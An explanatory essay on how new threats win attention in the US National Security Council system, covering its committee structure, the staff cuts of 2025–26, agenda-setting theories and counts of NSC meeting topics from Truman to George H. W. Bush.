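# How new threats win attention in crowded national security bureaucracies

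## How a threat reaches senior officials, and why their agenda is full

Agenda-setting in national security is the process by which a government's most senior officials come to spend time on one danger rather than another. The senior agenda consists of the matters that a president, cabinet-level officials or their deputies take up in a given period. It is short and usually full, so officials can take up a new matter only if they set another aside or work longer hours. Political scientists would call this saturation. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which has released the fullest records, and other governments may well work differently.

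In Washington the process runs through the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security decisions, whose staff prepare and coordinate them. Before the Second World War, presidents relied on ad hoc arrangements and informal groups of advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*. Congress created the council in 1947. It has three levels of committees below it, in descending order: the Principals Committee, for cabinet-level officials; the Deputies Committee, for their seconds-in-command; and working-level groups of assistant secretaries, now called Policy Coordination Committees. According to Curlee's *The Purge* (2026), Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to George H. W. Bush, built this four-tier structure in 1989, and every later administration kept it, at least formally. Curlee ran the NSC's intelligence programmes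 until the White House dismissed her in April 2025, and she writes as a critic of what followed.

### One warning, from analyst to president

Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency believes that a criminal group abroad has learned to corrupt the satellite timing signals that electricity grids depend on. Nothing has broken yet, and the evidence is a few intercepted messages and one odd incident that may have been an accident.

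The analyst's managers are the first people who can stop the warning. They may judge the evidence too thin to publish, or put the analyst back on a subject that customers have asked for. Reviewing a strange claim also takes staff, and fewer are now available. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, lost about 200 staff between 1 June and late July 2026, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in Techdirt's *In The Middle Of A War* (2026).

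Suppose the report convinces the head of the agency. Under the current rules, set out in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a memorandum that President Trump signed on his first day back in office, only voting members may propose agenda items. The Director of National Intelligence and the director of the CIA attend as advisers without a vote, as do their deputies one level down. The people whose job is to warn therefore have no formal right to put a warning on the agenda. They need a sponsor, either a voting cabinet member or someone on the NSC staff.

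On the NSC staff, the warning needs an owner, meaning an office or official responsible for the threat and entitled to raise it with superiors. Satellite timing could belong to the directorate for defence, for cyber security, for energy or for the region where the criminals live. New technology has often lacked a clear owner for this reason. Brookings' *How the NSC can better tackle emerging technology threats*, which drew on more than 25 interviews at the start of the Biden administration, found that successive staffs had divided technology threats among the cyber directorate and others, with inconsistent coverage and no coherent strategy. Sometimes no directorate exists to take the warning; in mid-2025, according to Curlee, the NSC had nobody working on Africa. In NOTUS's *Trump Is Operating With a Diminished National Security Council*, a source said that earlier that year foreign embassies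 and US agencies "had no idea who to contact".

If the matter has an owner, it goes to a Policy Coordination Committee, chaired by NSC staff, where the agencies work out options. Each agency has interests to protect. The Energy Department may not want to make utilities buy backup clocks, and the FBI may worry about harm to an investigation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process*, an essay addressed to Trump's incoming adviser Mike Waltz, argues that agencies can in effect veto options that threaten their interests, so the president often sees only options that every agency could accept. If the agencies can't agree on an option, the warning goes back for more work, which can take months.

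The principal deputy national security adviser chairs the Deputies Committee and sets its agenda. Members may propose items, but the chair decides "which, if any" to include. The committee must also ensure that issues it sends to more senior officials are properly analysed and ready for decision. This requirement is sensible, but it also gives anyone who dislikes a warning a respectable reason to send it back. The deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which draws up the president's spending plans, has a standing invitation, so somebody is likely to ask who will pay.

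At the Principals Committee the national security adviser controls the agenda in the same way, but an objection works differently there. The committee reaches consensus when every voting attendee backs the same option or abstains. If it doesn't reach consensus and at least one voter formally objects, the matter goes up to the full council. The principals also vote separately on whether a matter needs the president, and a single dissenter is enough to send it up. On paper, a rival secretary who objects at this level therefore moves the warning up, so the veto that the Federation of American Scientists essay describes must occur mostly at lower levels, when assistant secretaries draft the options. It is harder to fight the chair's decision to leave a warning off the agenda than a rival's objection, because the White House memorandum lets members who think the minutes are wrong appeal to the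 White House chief of staff but provides no appeal for an item that never made the agenda.

The president comes last and can say "not now" without giving a reason. In *Tyranny of the Inbox* (2026), Neil Snyder, a political scientist at the US Army War College, calls this last step the chokepoint of the whole system. The lower tiers exist so that officials can deal with most matters without the president, but the hardest ones all go to that one person.

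### Channels outside the committees

A warning can bypass levels of the bureaucracy by appearing in the President's Daily Brief, a classified summary of intelligence for the president and a short list of other readers. An item in the brief can reach the president within a day of an analyst finishing it. But it competes with that morning's other items, and its inclusion doesn't give anyone the job of acting on it. The brief also goes only to authorised readers. After the White House sent most career NSC staff home in January 2025, Curlee recalls, the remaining officials had to work out who those readers were.

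The annual threat assessment is slower and more public. The Director of National Intelligence uses it to tell Congress which dangers the agencies judge most serious. A threat mentioned there gains standing, and a legislator can ask an agency head about it under oath. But the list is long, and adding a paragraph to it doesn't force anyone to drop anything.

Presidential directives carry more weight because they are signed orders to the departments. New presidents set the structure of their NSC within about a month, according to CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*; Trump took eight days in 2017 and Biden fifteen in 2021. The core issues they build into that structure then shape the schedule of meetings. In the second Trump term, the three directives that followed the one on NSC structure in the Federation of American Scientists list dealt with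 Iran, foreign investment and the southern border, all by mid-April 2025. Officials who want attention for a threat the transition team overlooked have to tie it to a subject like these or displace one.

New funding also depends on the budget calendar. The president normally sends Congress a budget request early in the year for a fiscal year that starts in October. If the president becomes convinced in March 2027 that a threat needs new money, it is just too late for the fiscal 2028 request, and the first money would ordinarily arrive in October 2028, nineteen months later. To move faster, Congress can pass emergency supplemental funding, agencies can shift some existing funds, or the White House can amend a request it has already sent. The OMB director amended the fiscal 2027 request in June 2026 with *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson FY27 Budget Amendments* (Vought, 2026), which covered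 seven departments, among others. Most of those changes brought the figures into line with policies the budget already assumed, so the letter shows that requests can be amended, but not that new threats often get funded this way.

A threat reaches senior officials fastest through conversation. *White House Dismisses Scores of National Security Council Staff*, by Nakashima and Taylor, reports that in April 2025 the activist Laura Loomer visited the Oval Office and urged Trump to remove disloyal officials, and that the White House fired at least five senior NSC aides. No committee had prepared the matter. Informal access seems to have governed much larger questions too. Trump relied on a narrow circle, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the envoy Steve Witkoff, in deliberating over war with Iran, according to a CNN investigation summarised in Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House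 war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026). One former official described a "fear of bringing bad news to the president". A new threat is almost always bad news, so a system that runs on personal access may be slower to take up a stranger's warning than the president's own concerns.

### Awareness, time, a decision, money

People who say that a government "ignored" a threat, or "took it seriously", can mean four different things. Officials may have read or heard the warning, given it time on the senior agenda, made a decision about it, or put money or staff behind that decision. With the timing signals, the president could read an item on Tuesday, the deputies could discuss it for forty minutes the next week without choosing an option, and a directive could follow in the summer with no funds attached.

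Senior officials can spend time on a threat without reaching a decision. This is familiar enough that the White House memorandum has the NSC's executive secretary record, after each meeting of the Principals Committee, "what was not decided". Officials can also know about a threat without planning for it. Before the Iran war, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned Trump that Iran might well close the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026 without, in Curlee's account, clear planning for a closure, and Iran closed the strait.

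The four also need not come in order. The technology threats in the Brookings interviews had some staff working on them, scattered across several directorates, before anyone had settled on a strategy. An agency can also spend its existing budget on a danger that no cabinet secretary has discussed. Each of the four leaves a different kind of record (briefing papers, meeting minutes, directives, appropriations), so a study that counts only one kind does not measure the other three.

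### Why there is so little room

The NSC staff grew for decades, partly because the end of the Cold War brought more issues that needed coordination across more agencies, according to Brookings' *A New NSC for a New Administration*. Published figures are easy to misread because some count only policy staff and others count everybody, including the people who run communications and book travel. NOTUS's figures double from about 200 people under George W. Bush to roughly 400 under Obama, while personnel data that a former Biden official gave to Nakashima and Taylor put the policy staff at 204 under Bush and 222 under Obama. Most of the argument about "bloat" comes from this difference in counting. The table gives only policy staff, as far as the sources allow.

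| Administration | Policy staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | about 50 | NOTUS |
| Clinton | about 100 | Curlee |
| George W. Bush | 204 | Nakashima and Taylor |
| Obama | 222 | Nakashima and Taylor |
| Trump, first term | 119 | Nakashima and Taylor |
| Biden, near the end | 186 | Nakashima and Taylor |
| Trump, June 2025 | under 50 | NOTUS |
| Trump, June 2026 | under 100 | Ynet, citing CNN |

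The staff shrank in stages in 2025. On 22 January the White House told 160 career officials on loan from other agencies to leave. More left in April, and again after Trump removed Waltz as national security adviser on 1 May. Later that month the White House set out to halve a total staff of about 350, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). NPR's *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup* reports that the Middle East section went from ten people to five in one afternoon. The plan also called for fewer committees, meeting less often, according to Politico, as cited in a news article on the website of Renmin University of China. This may matter more for new threats than the staff cuts, because fewer committee meetings leave less time to discuss them.

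Supporters of the cuts have a serious case. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, and his colleague Alexander Gray argued in American Global Strategies' *Now is the time to get the National Security Council right* (2025) that the staff had grown far beyond its founders' intentions and that 60 policy staff would be enough. The large staff had not eased the load on senior officials. War on the Rocks (2015) complained that the process under Obama pushed too many decisions up to the principals, who debated tactical details and began their own jobs only after a full day of meetings. Extra staff can prepare more matters for cabinet secretaries, but they cannot give them more time to deal with those matters.

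A small staff reduces senior officials' workload only if the president lets departments decide more for themselves. Philip Gordon, a former adviser to Vice President Harris, doubted in 2025 that Trump would do this, and later reporting supports his doubt. In *White House national security official Andy Baker to depart administration*, Slattery (2026) reported in August that the administration has often handled its biggest foreign policy problems among the principals and delegated little even to its highest-level staff. Curlee wrote in July that regular meetings at assistant-secretary level had never resumed. Homeland security is an exception. By her account, the adviser Stephen Miller's side of the system, which also handles counterterrorism and cyber matters, ran "like clockwork". A threat in Miller's portfolio may now reach senior officials more easily than one outside it.

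The NSC shows signs of partial recovery. It began rehiring in mid-2025, starting with Asia experts. Rubio's allies took over key posts in the spring of 2026, which could restore some of the council's influence, according to Geo News' *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (2026), a Reuters report. Curtis (2026) reported in *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* that Trump formally made Rubio national security adviser in September while he remained secretary of state. Rubio therefore decides what the principals discuss while also running the State Department.

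### The warnings nobody counts

Most studies of neglected threats start from a disaster and look for earlier warnings. They nearly always find some, but the existence of warnings is much weaker evidence of bad judgement than it seems.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that officials receive 500 warnings over ten years, each about as strong as the one on timing signals. They act on none of them, and ten come true. An inquiry into the ten disasters will find a neglected warning each time, a failure rate of 100 per cent. But any given warning had only a one in fifty chance of coming true, and acting on all of them would have taken 500 places on the senior agenda to catch ten. That could still be the right policy. If senior attention reliably prevents the harm, acting on every warning is worthwhile whenever preventing one disaster is worth more than fifty times whatever one discussion displaces.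 The inquiry cannot establish whether that condition holds, because it never examined the other 490 warnings, which officials rightly ignored or which concerned threats that faded without their help.

Successes are also missing from the evidence, because when officials take up a threat and head it off, there is no disaster to study. Snyder says his own research on NSC meetings has a version of this problem, because what a president attends to today may affect which crises arise later, and social scientists struggle to separate the two. He declines to claim that neglect of quieter matters caused particular crises.

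The dispute over the 2025 cuts has the same problem. Curlee cites the Iran war as evidence that the missing staff were needed, but she also describes the failure to plan for post-war Iraq, which happened under a president with some 204 policy staff. A White House official made the same kind of inference from a success, telling NOTUS that the Iran–Israel ceasefire of June 2025 proved the smaller team was working. Neither side has a count of what the large and small staffs each caught and missed.

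Such a count would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew which would come true. Minutes showing what the principals left undecided would be a start, but they cover only warnings that reached the Principals Committee, and secrecy rules will keep most of the minutes closed for years.

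## Theories of how problems win official attention

Nobody has a list of warnings made in advance, so researchers have mostly asked more broadly how any problem gets a busy government's attention. Much of their work goes back to Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics. In a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length, he argued that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared information to rabbits and attention to the lettuce they eat. When there are many rabbits, lettuce is scarce, and in the same way somebody has to decide which information gets attention.

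Simon also pointed out that the burden of information falls mostly on its readers. If forty senior officials each spend half an hour on a report about satellite timing signals, they use twenty hours between them, however little time the analyst spent writing it. A new office therefore lightens the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it sends out. An NSC staff that doubled in size and wrote twice as many memoranda would leave cabinet secretaries worse off, which fits the complaints about overloaded principals in the Obama years.

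All this explains why officials must ignore most of what reaches them, but it doesn't tell us which warnings they will pick.

### Downs's cycle of alarm and boredom

The American economist Anthony Downs described a cycle of public attention in "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 article about public interest in the environment. At first only specialists care about a problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and believes that a vigorous effort will solve it. Interest declines as people slowly realise what the solution would cost. The problem then enters a long final stage in which it gets less attention, but with what Downs called "spasmodic recurrences of interest" (quoted in Cahn). Dramatic events can set off the alarm, but so can other causes, according to the passage reposted in Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018).

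If Downs is right, the analyst warning about timing signals should expect attention to come suddenly and fade soon after someone works out the price of backup clocks. Downs also thought that issues compete for attention, so interest in timing signals may fall sooner if interest in another issue rises (displacement).

Downs was writing about the American public and domestic issues rather than the senior agenda. Petersen has applied the cycle to international events, but she too was explaining the public's attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle inside government. It used official records to count the organisations that the US federal government created, replaced or abolished between March 1933 and July 1982, and found 2,071 such changes. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Defence organisations went through 13 changes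 in 1933–39, 250 in the 1940s, 81 in the 1950s, 29 in the 1960s and 38 from 1970 to mid-1982. Downs would expect the drop after the war, but activity never fell back to its 1930s level. In the five areas that Peters and Hogwood singled out, activity averaged 66 per cent more after the peak decade than before. Their figures for housing are an exception, with 16 changes in the 1930s, 32 in the 1940s, and 13, 20 and 16 in the three later periods.

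Activity probably stays high because an agency that a government sets up during the alarm has staff and clients who will fight to keep it. Peters and Hogwood mainly criticise Downs for working from impressions and never making clear whether government acts before interest fades or only after. If it acts before, the alarm has a permanent effect. Downs did write, however, that problems which have been through the cycle "almost always receive a higher average level of attention" than undiscovered ones. The count of organisations doesn't measure how much time senior officials spent on a problem, and creating a bureau may let them stop thinking about it.

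### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport, and published his theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that three processes, or streams, run largely independently of one another. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists draft and redraft proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of staff and shifts in the public mood. Now and then the three come together briefly, in what Kingdon called a policy window. A policy entrepreneur, someone willing to put time and reputation into a cause, has to be ready to connect them before the window closes.

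Suppose an engineer at a utility has had a costed plan for backup clocks ready for five years. A new energy secretary takes office wanting an early success, and that month a timing error trips a substation. The plan now has a problem to solve and a sponsor. A year earlier or later, it might have had neither. Some policy windows open on a schedule, such as the first weeks of a presidency, so a policy entrepreneur can prepare for them.

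People can also agree that a problem is serious but disagree about what kind of problem it is. May, Jochim and Pump (2013), in *Political Limits to the Processing of Policy Problems*, adopt Kingdon's point that a policy window will not open unless policymakers focus on the same aspects of a problem. Corrupted timing signals, for example, could be a crime, foreign aggression or a maintenance failure. If the FBI, the Pentagon and the Energy Department each frame the problem differently, all three may be worried and the window may still not open.

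Critics have long said that Kingdon's theory is hard to falsify. A researcher can explain any policy change by finding a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment, and any failure by saying that one of them was missing. Researchers seem able to identify a policy window only after someone has used it.

His defenders reply that chance plays a large part in the process he described, so it is unreasonable to demand that he predict single cases. They also say that the theory yields testable claims if researchers record the state of each stream before they know the outcome. For example, a proposal that specialists consider unworkable should fail even when the politics are favourable. Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer set out hypotheses of this kind in 2015. The second reply is much better, but it requires researchers to study cases in which everything seemed ready and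 nothing happened, which people rarely write up.

### Birkland on disasters

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) emphasizes the focusing event, a sudden and fairly rare event that does harm or shows that greater harm is possible. The public learns of it at about the same time as officials do, so officials lose their usual chance to decide how, or whether, to present the news. The event also gives evidence and an audience to groups that had been losing an argument.

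May and colleagues report Birkland's finding that attention to a disaster lasts only where organised groups can make use of the event. Their example is the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which was as much about ocean health as about fishing communities, but policymakers concentrated on what BP would pay to local economies. Officials see little benefit in tackling a problem that has no advocates, and May and colleagues list ocean health, critical infrastructure and terrorism among the problems whose publics are weakly organised. The last two are national security matters, so a focusing event may bring less attention to a new security threat than to, say, a dangerous drug with thousands of angry patients.

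Secrecy makes this worse. Suppose criminals corrupt the timing signals for nine seconds, the grid holds, and only readers of the President's Daily Brief find out. The attack alarms officials, but it isn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense because the public hasn't learned of it. No outside group can use it, and any official who would rather forget it can quietly do so.

A researcher can apply Birkland's definition of a "focusing" event to an earthquake or an oil spill without knowing what Congress did next. That is a fair reply to the obvious objection that the idea is circular because we call an event "focusing" only if it focused attention, and forget the others. Many writers who borrow his term don't apply his definition and begin instead with the disasters that changed policy.

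### The Copenhagen School and threat images

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the leading members of the Copenhagen School, set out their theory of securitization in 1998 to explain what people do when they call something a security matter. A speaker with some authority claims that something people value, such as the state or the nation, faces a threat to its existence, and asks for measures that the ordinary rules would not permit. This attempt at securitization succeeds if the relevant audience accepts the claim. Vultee's *Securitization as a Theory of Media Effects* similarly defines the process as an effort by political actors to build consensus around an imminent threat to a state's physical or cultural survival. Its examples include terrorism and immigration.

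Whether a threat wins official attention can depend heavily on what it is said to endanger. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, argue that the security of networks and of individuals becomes politically important through its connection to something collective, such as the state, society or the economy. An analyst applying this argument to a threat to clocks, for example, would focus on the prospect of the country losing electricity.

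Critics ask who the audience is. For a public campaign it might be voters or Congress, but in the NSC system it may be five or six people in a closed room who may never say whether they were convinced. *Ideas, identities and internalization* addresses part of this difficulty by looking at the decision-makers themselves. In its account, entrepreneurs spread an idea of a threat, national and domestic identities help determine which ideas get through, and leaders must internalise the idea before they act on it. This account is more complete, but it is difficult to observe whether a secretary of state has internalised anything.

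Other critics complain that the Copenhagen School neglects whether the danger is real. Its defenders can reply that how a claim wins acceptance is a separate question from whether it deserves to. This seems right, but a further problem is that every matter competing for the principals' time on a crowded agenda is already labeled national security. Securitization can explain how computer failures came to be on that agenda, but it is less helpful in explaining how they could take priority over Iran.

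In *Setting the Agenda of Threats* (2002), the Swedish researchers Johan Eriksson and Erik Noreen proposed a model to explain why some threat images reach the political agenda and others do not. A threat image is the picture of a danger that people hold or promote, which may be more or less alarming than the danger itself. Answering their question requires comparing images that reached the agenda with images that did not. The latter are hard to find, since a warning that no senior official took up may have left only a file.

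### Long quiet, then a jump

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described policy as long periods of stability interrupted by bursts of rapid change, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Most of the time, a small circle of officials and interest groups controls policy on a subject, shares a view of it and changes little. Then outsiders describe the subject in a new way and take it to a committee or court that the circle doesn't control. As people get involved, they draw in others, and policy can change more in a year than it did in the previous twenty.

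Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, traced much of this to the effort of making a decision. Someone has to notice that a decision is needed, find out more, get the relevant parties to agree, and carry out the agreement. They think that in advanced democracies, reaching agreement takes far more effort than carrying it out. An agency that blocks an option in a Policy Coordination Committee makes agreement harder to reach. Together, these institutional obstacles act as friction, delaying a response until the pressure for it passes a threshold.

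The model has few parts. Let S be the strength of this month's evidence and U the evidence from earlier months that officials have not answered. The pressure on them is P = S + U. If C is the threshold, the response R is:

R = β × P, if P is greater than C

R = λ × β × S, if it is not.

The number β (beta) sets how strongly officials react once the pressure passes the threshold. The number λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of new evidence that they answer even below it. Whatever they leave unanswered goes into U for the following month. (The printed formula counts the backlog only towards the threshold, but Jones and Baumgartner describe it as adding to the next signal's strength, and the version here follows their description.)

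Suppose that C is 15, β is 1, λ is 0, and evidence about the timing signals arrives at a steady 2 units a month. For seven months officials do nothing while the pressure climbs from 2 to 14. In the eighth month it reaches 16, and they respond with 16 units, eight times what that month's evidence would have justified by itself. The backlog then drops to zero and the cycle repeats.

The table varies the example. In each case the regular evidence is still 2 units a month unless the table gives another figure.

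| What happens | Response before the jump | Month of the jump | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | none | 8 | 16 |
| Officials answer a quarter of new evidence at once (λ = 0.25) | 0.5 a month | 10 | 15.5 |
| Month 5 brings reassuring news, worth −6 | none | 12 | 16 |
| A small power failure adds 3 in month 7 | none | 7 | 17 |
| The same power failure happens in month 1 | none | 7 | 17 |

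The second row shows how a small gesture, such as a working group, can delay a larger response. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that a power failure contributes just as much in month one as in month seven. The failure in month seven looks like the obvious cause of everything that follows, but after the failure in month one, officials appear to ignore it and then act six months later for no reason. Someone who studies only disasters and the responses immediately after them will therefore give too much credit to the last event before a response.

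Jones and Baumgartner ran their model for a million periods, drawing random signals from a normal distribution, or bell curve. When they set λ to 1, so that officials responded immediately to every signal, the responses also followed a bell curve, whatever the threshold. With appreciable friction, the responses always included far more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would. This pattern resembled the record of US budget changes, which contains even more of both extremes. Jones and Baumgartner concluded that friction was only part of the explanation, and that the simulation probably fell short because it left out bandwagons and the mental limits of individual officials.

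Officials tend to fix on one indicator of a threat, though it would be more sensible to weigh several together. Jones and Baumgartner simulated the effect of this with five indicators. The results were close to a bell curve when all five counted equally, but extreme reactions became much more common when one indicator had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each. As a real case, they cite the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where officials had plenty of information about problems but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared.

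The main objection to this account is that it describes a pattern across many subjects but can't predict which threat will suddenly win attention, or when. For example, there is no known value of C for the Deputies Committee. Jones and Baumgartner largely accept this objection, and argue that researchers should test a theory of policy against the full distribution of policy changes instead of explaining each change separately. That approach is reasonable for political scientists but of little use to an analyst with a single warning.

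The argument also assumes that signals from the world, once officials add them up, would follow a bell curve, so any sudden jumps in attention must come from government. Jones and Baumgartner acknowledge that single indicators often don't follow one, but reply that a combination of many will, as long as no one indicator dominates. This reply is less convincing for national security than it would be for farm subsidies, because a few wars cause most of the damage from war, and the same is true of pandemics. If danger itself increases in sudden jumps, some jumps in attention may be proportionate.

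In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found that friction increases at later stages of the policy process in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Advocates should therefore find it easier to get a hearing for a new threat than to get money to address it.

### How agencies organise their attention

The friction model treats government as a single unit, whereas May, Workman and Jones (2008) studied attention within agencies. In *Organizing Attention*, they argued that the way an agency distributes its attention affects how it responds when policymakers change their priorities. They traced federal agencies' attention to terrorism as the subject gained prominence in the 1980s and 1990s and became a leading issue after the attacks of September 2001. The new Department of Homeland Security concentrated authority over the threat at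 the top, which gave its leaders the prospect of controlling both the content and the speed of policy. In practice their control was narrow, because a few people can attend to only a few issues.

It is hard to know how much of this came from centralisation, because the department was also new and had to combine 22 existing agencies while doing its job. Still, the reasoning applies to any arrangement in which one person must approve everything, including the present one, in which Marco Rubio is both secretary of state and national security adviser.

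Spreading attention out also creates problems. May, Jochim and Pump contrast the financial crisis of 2008 with the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks. In the financial crisis, the institutions that handled banking, insurance and securities were used to working together, and power quickly became concentrated in the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve. After the attacks, congressional committees worked separately, each with its own definition of the problem. People who dealt with food, for instance, could take the hijackings as a warning that food might be poisoned. May, Sapotichne and Workman (2009) studied such disruptions, which affect many policy areas at once, in *Widespread Policy Disruption*.

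People in close-knit institutions tend to treat a new problem as an old one because they always work together. An unfamiliar threat may therefore go to a close-knit group that mistakes it for a familiar one, or to a dozen scattered groups that each interpret it differently.

An organisation's size may also matter. Workman, Robinson and Bark (2024), in *Organisation, information processing, and policy change in US federal bureaucracies*, analysed 63,289 items on the federal regulatory agenda from 2008 to 2016. Larger organisations changed more smoothly, and smaller ones were more prone to abrupt shifts, contrary to the common belief that small organisations adapt better. If the same were true of White House staffs, the cuts of 2025 would have made the senior agenda shift more abruptly. But the study compared departments, independent boards and government corporations, so it is only weak evidence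 about White House staffs.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ on whether a new threat needs a disaster to win attention, whether it needs a ready proposal, and whether that attention has to fade. They often seem compatible because each can plausibly explain the same event.

| Theory | Is a disaster necessary? | Does a ready proposal matter? | Must attention fade? |
|---|---|---|---|
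| Downs | No, but one can start the alarm | Not for the alarm itself | Yes, though not to its old level |
| Kingdon | No, a new government can open a window | Yes, for a decision | The window closes, but another may open |
| Birkland | Usually, for sudden attention | It helps groups that have one | Yes, unless organised groups keep pressing |
| Copenhagen School | No, a claim can be enough if the audience accepts it | Only as a demand for emergency measures | No, the label can last for years |
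| Baumgartner and Jones | No, steady evidence can be enough | It plays no part in the friction model | Pressure drops after a response, but the new policy can last |

The sharpest disagreement about disasters is between Birkland and Jones and Baumgartner's friction model. Both would expect a burst of activity after a serious attack, so a researcher could test them by comparing similar attacks that followed different amounts of ignored evidence. If the response depended on how much evidence had been ignored, Jones and Baumgartner would be right. If it depended on how public the attack was and who was organised to exploit it, that would favour Birkland. Research on failed warnings would help only if it recorded the evidence officials had before the attack as carefully as the attack itself.

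The dispute over whether a problem needs a proposal to reach the agenda is partly about what "agenda" means. Kingdon distinguished the subjects that officials are paying attention to from the shorter list on which they are about to decide. He thought that a problem could get officials' attention without a proposal but would seldom come up for decision without one. On his account, the deputies might well spend forty minutes discussing corrupted timing signals without a plan. If they regularly went on to make decisions without one, that would count against his claim.

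Whether attention must fade depends even more on what one measures. The principals may stop discussing a threat in the same year that its new office hires two hundred people, so attention would appear to fade, as Downs predicted, if measured by meetings but not if measured by staff. A fair test would track both for the same threat, from before the alarm until years after it.

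## What counts of meetings, speeches and budgets show

Meeting records reflect senior officials' agenda more closely than the other records researchers can count, because presidents meet their security advisers in secret but make speeches partly for an audience.

Snyder (2025) counted the topics that nine presidents, from Truman to George H. W. Bush, took up at formal NSC meetings. He took the topics from a reference work edited by Robert T. Davis and checked them against other public lists. The count starts in September 1947, when the council began work, and ends in January 1993, because the government normally keeps such records secret for 25 years. It covers 1,010 meetings and 2,738 items, or about 2.7 items per meeting.

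Presidents differed widely from the average. Eisenhower held 354 meetings with an average of 3.5 items each, while Nixon held 88 with an average of 1.1, so under Nixon a new matter nearly always needed its own meeting. Presidents also met with their councils more often when they were new to office. The eight who had a council in their first year held an average of 32 meetings that year (256 in total), while the seven who had one in their fourth year held an average of about 15 (107 in total). This fits Kingdon's point that the start of a presidency is a predictable policy window.

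### How often a crisis reached the president's council

To find out how crises affected the agenda, Snyder used a separate academic data set, International Crisis Behavior. It lists 292 international crises for the period, 47 of which directly involved the United States. On an average meeting day, more than two crises were under way.

A computer program then searched each meeting's topics for keywords linked to the crises under way at the time. For the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948–49, the keywords were Berlin, Germany, Soviet and USSR. Truman's council met 25 times during that crisis, and the program found a match in 16 of those meetings.

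Berlin got far more attention than most crises. Presidents held 901 meetings while at least one crisis was under way, but they discussed a crisis at only 236 of these (26 per cent). Crises account for 277 of the 2,738 items. Presidents convened the council about every 17 days whether or not there was a crisis.

Snyder finds this inattention surprising, given how dangerous American leaders thought the world was. But five out of six crises on the list did not directly involve the United States, which makes the inattention less surprising. Still, a warning about satellite timing signals, issued before anything had broken, would have had to compete for a place on an agenda that usually left out even events scholars later classed as international crises.

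A president could leave a growing danger off the formal agenda for months, as Truman did before the Berlin blockade. His council met nine times between January and June 1948 but held no meeting devoted to the Soviet threat. In that period communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, cabled that war "might come with dramatic suddenness". The Soviet Union closed the routes to Berlin on 24 June. Four days later Truman discussed the blockade with his secretaries of state and defence outside the council, which first took it up on 1 July.

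### What a crisis displaces

The main evidence on displacement comes from comparing three kinds of meeting.

| Kind of meeting | Meetings | Crisis items per meeting | Other items per meeting | All items per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took up a current crisis | 236 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Held during a crisis but took none up | 665 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Held when no crisis was under way | 109 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

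The first two rows show 1.2 crisis items added to the agenda and about 0.4 other items lost. A crisis therefore gets roughly a third of its room from other matters, and the rest comes from a longer agenda. The loss would be 1.2 items if the agenda had a fixed length and zero if it could grow without limit.

This comparison could mislead if, for example, the presidents who discussed crises most also preferred short agendas. Snyder therefore used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. He controlled for differences between presidencies and between years in office, as well as the number of crises under way, which party controlled Congress, the president's approval rating, election campaigns, major wars, unemployment, consumer prices and America's share of world power. With these controls, meetings that took up a crisis had 0.6 fewer other items on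 average than meetings that did not. This raises the estimated share of a crisis's agenda space that came from other matters to about half.

Over 236 meetings, the loss comes to about 141 items, roughly a fifth of the other business those meetings would have handled. That is only about a twentieth of all the other business presidents handled at the council in 45 years. In the model, the amount of other business fell when the president took up a crisis, but did not change with the number of crises in the world.

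These figures give the analyst with the timing signals a rough idea of the odds. Suppose the warning is one of three ordinary items planned for a meeting, and a crisis breaks out the day before. If the NSC staff chose what to drop at random, the warning would have about a one in five chance of losing its place. But they are likely to drop whatever can wait, and the count doesn't separate new threats from routine business, so the real risk to an unfamiliar threat could be much higher.

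The count also does not show what happened to the 141 items afterwards. Snyder's model treats each meeting as independent of the others. If the staff moved a paper on arms control to a meeting two weeks later, the president still dealt with it, and the crisis only delayed it. To find out, someone would have to follow individual topics from planned agendas to later meetings.

Another difficulty, shown in the third row of the table, is that presidents discussed 2.2 other items when no crisis was under way, the same number as when they were dealing with one. Compared with quiet periods, then, crises did not displace other items. Snyder prefers the comparison with other meetings held during crises, and suggests that a dangerous world makes presidents more attentive to security in general. His explanation is plausible, and his choice is defensible because those meetings were held in similar conditions.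 But there were only 109 meetings in quiet periods, and it is hard to say how many items a president would have discussed without the crisis.

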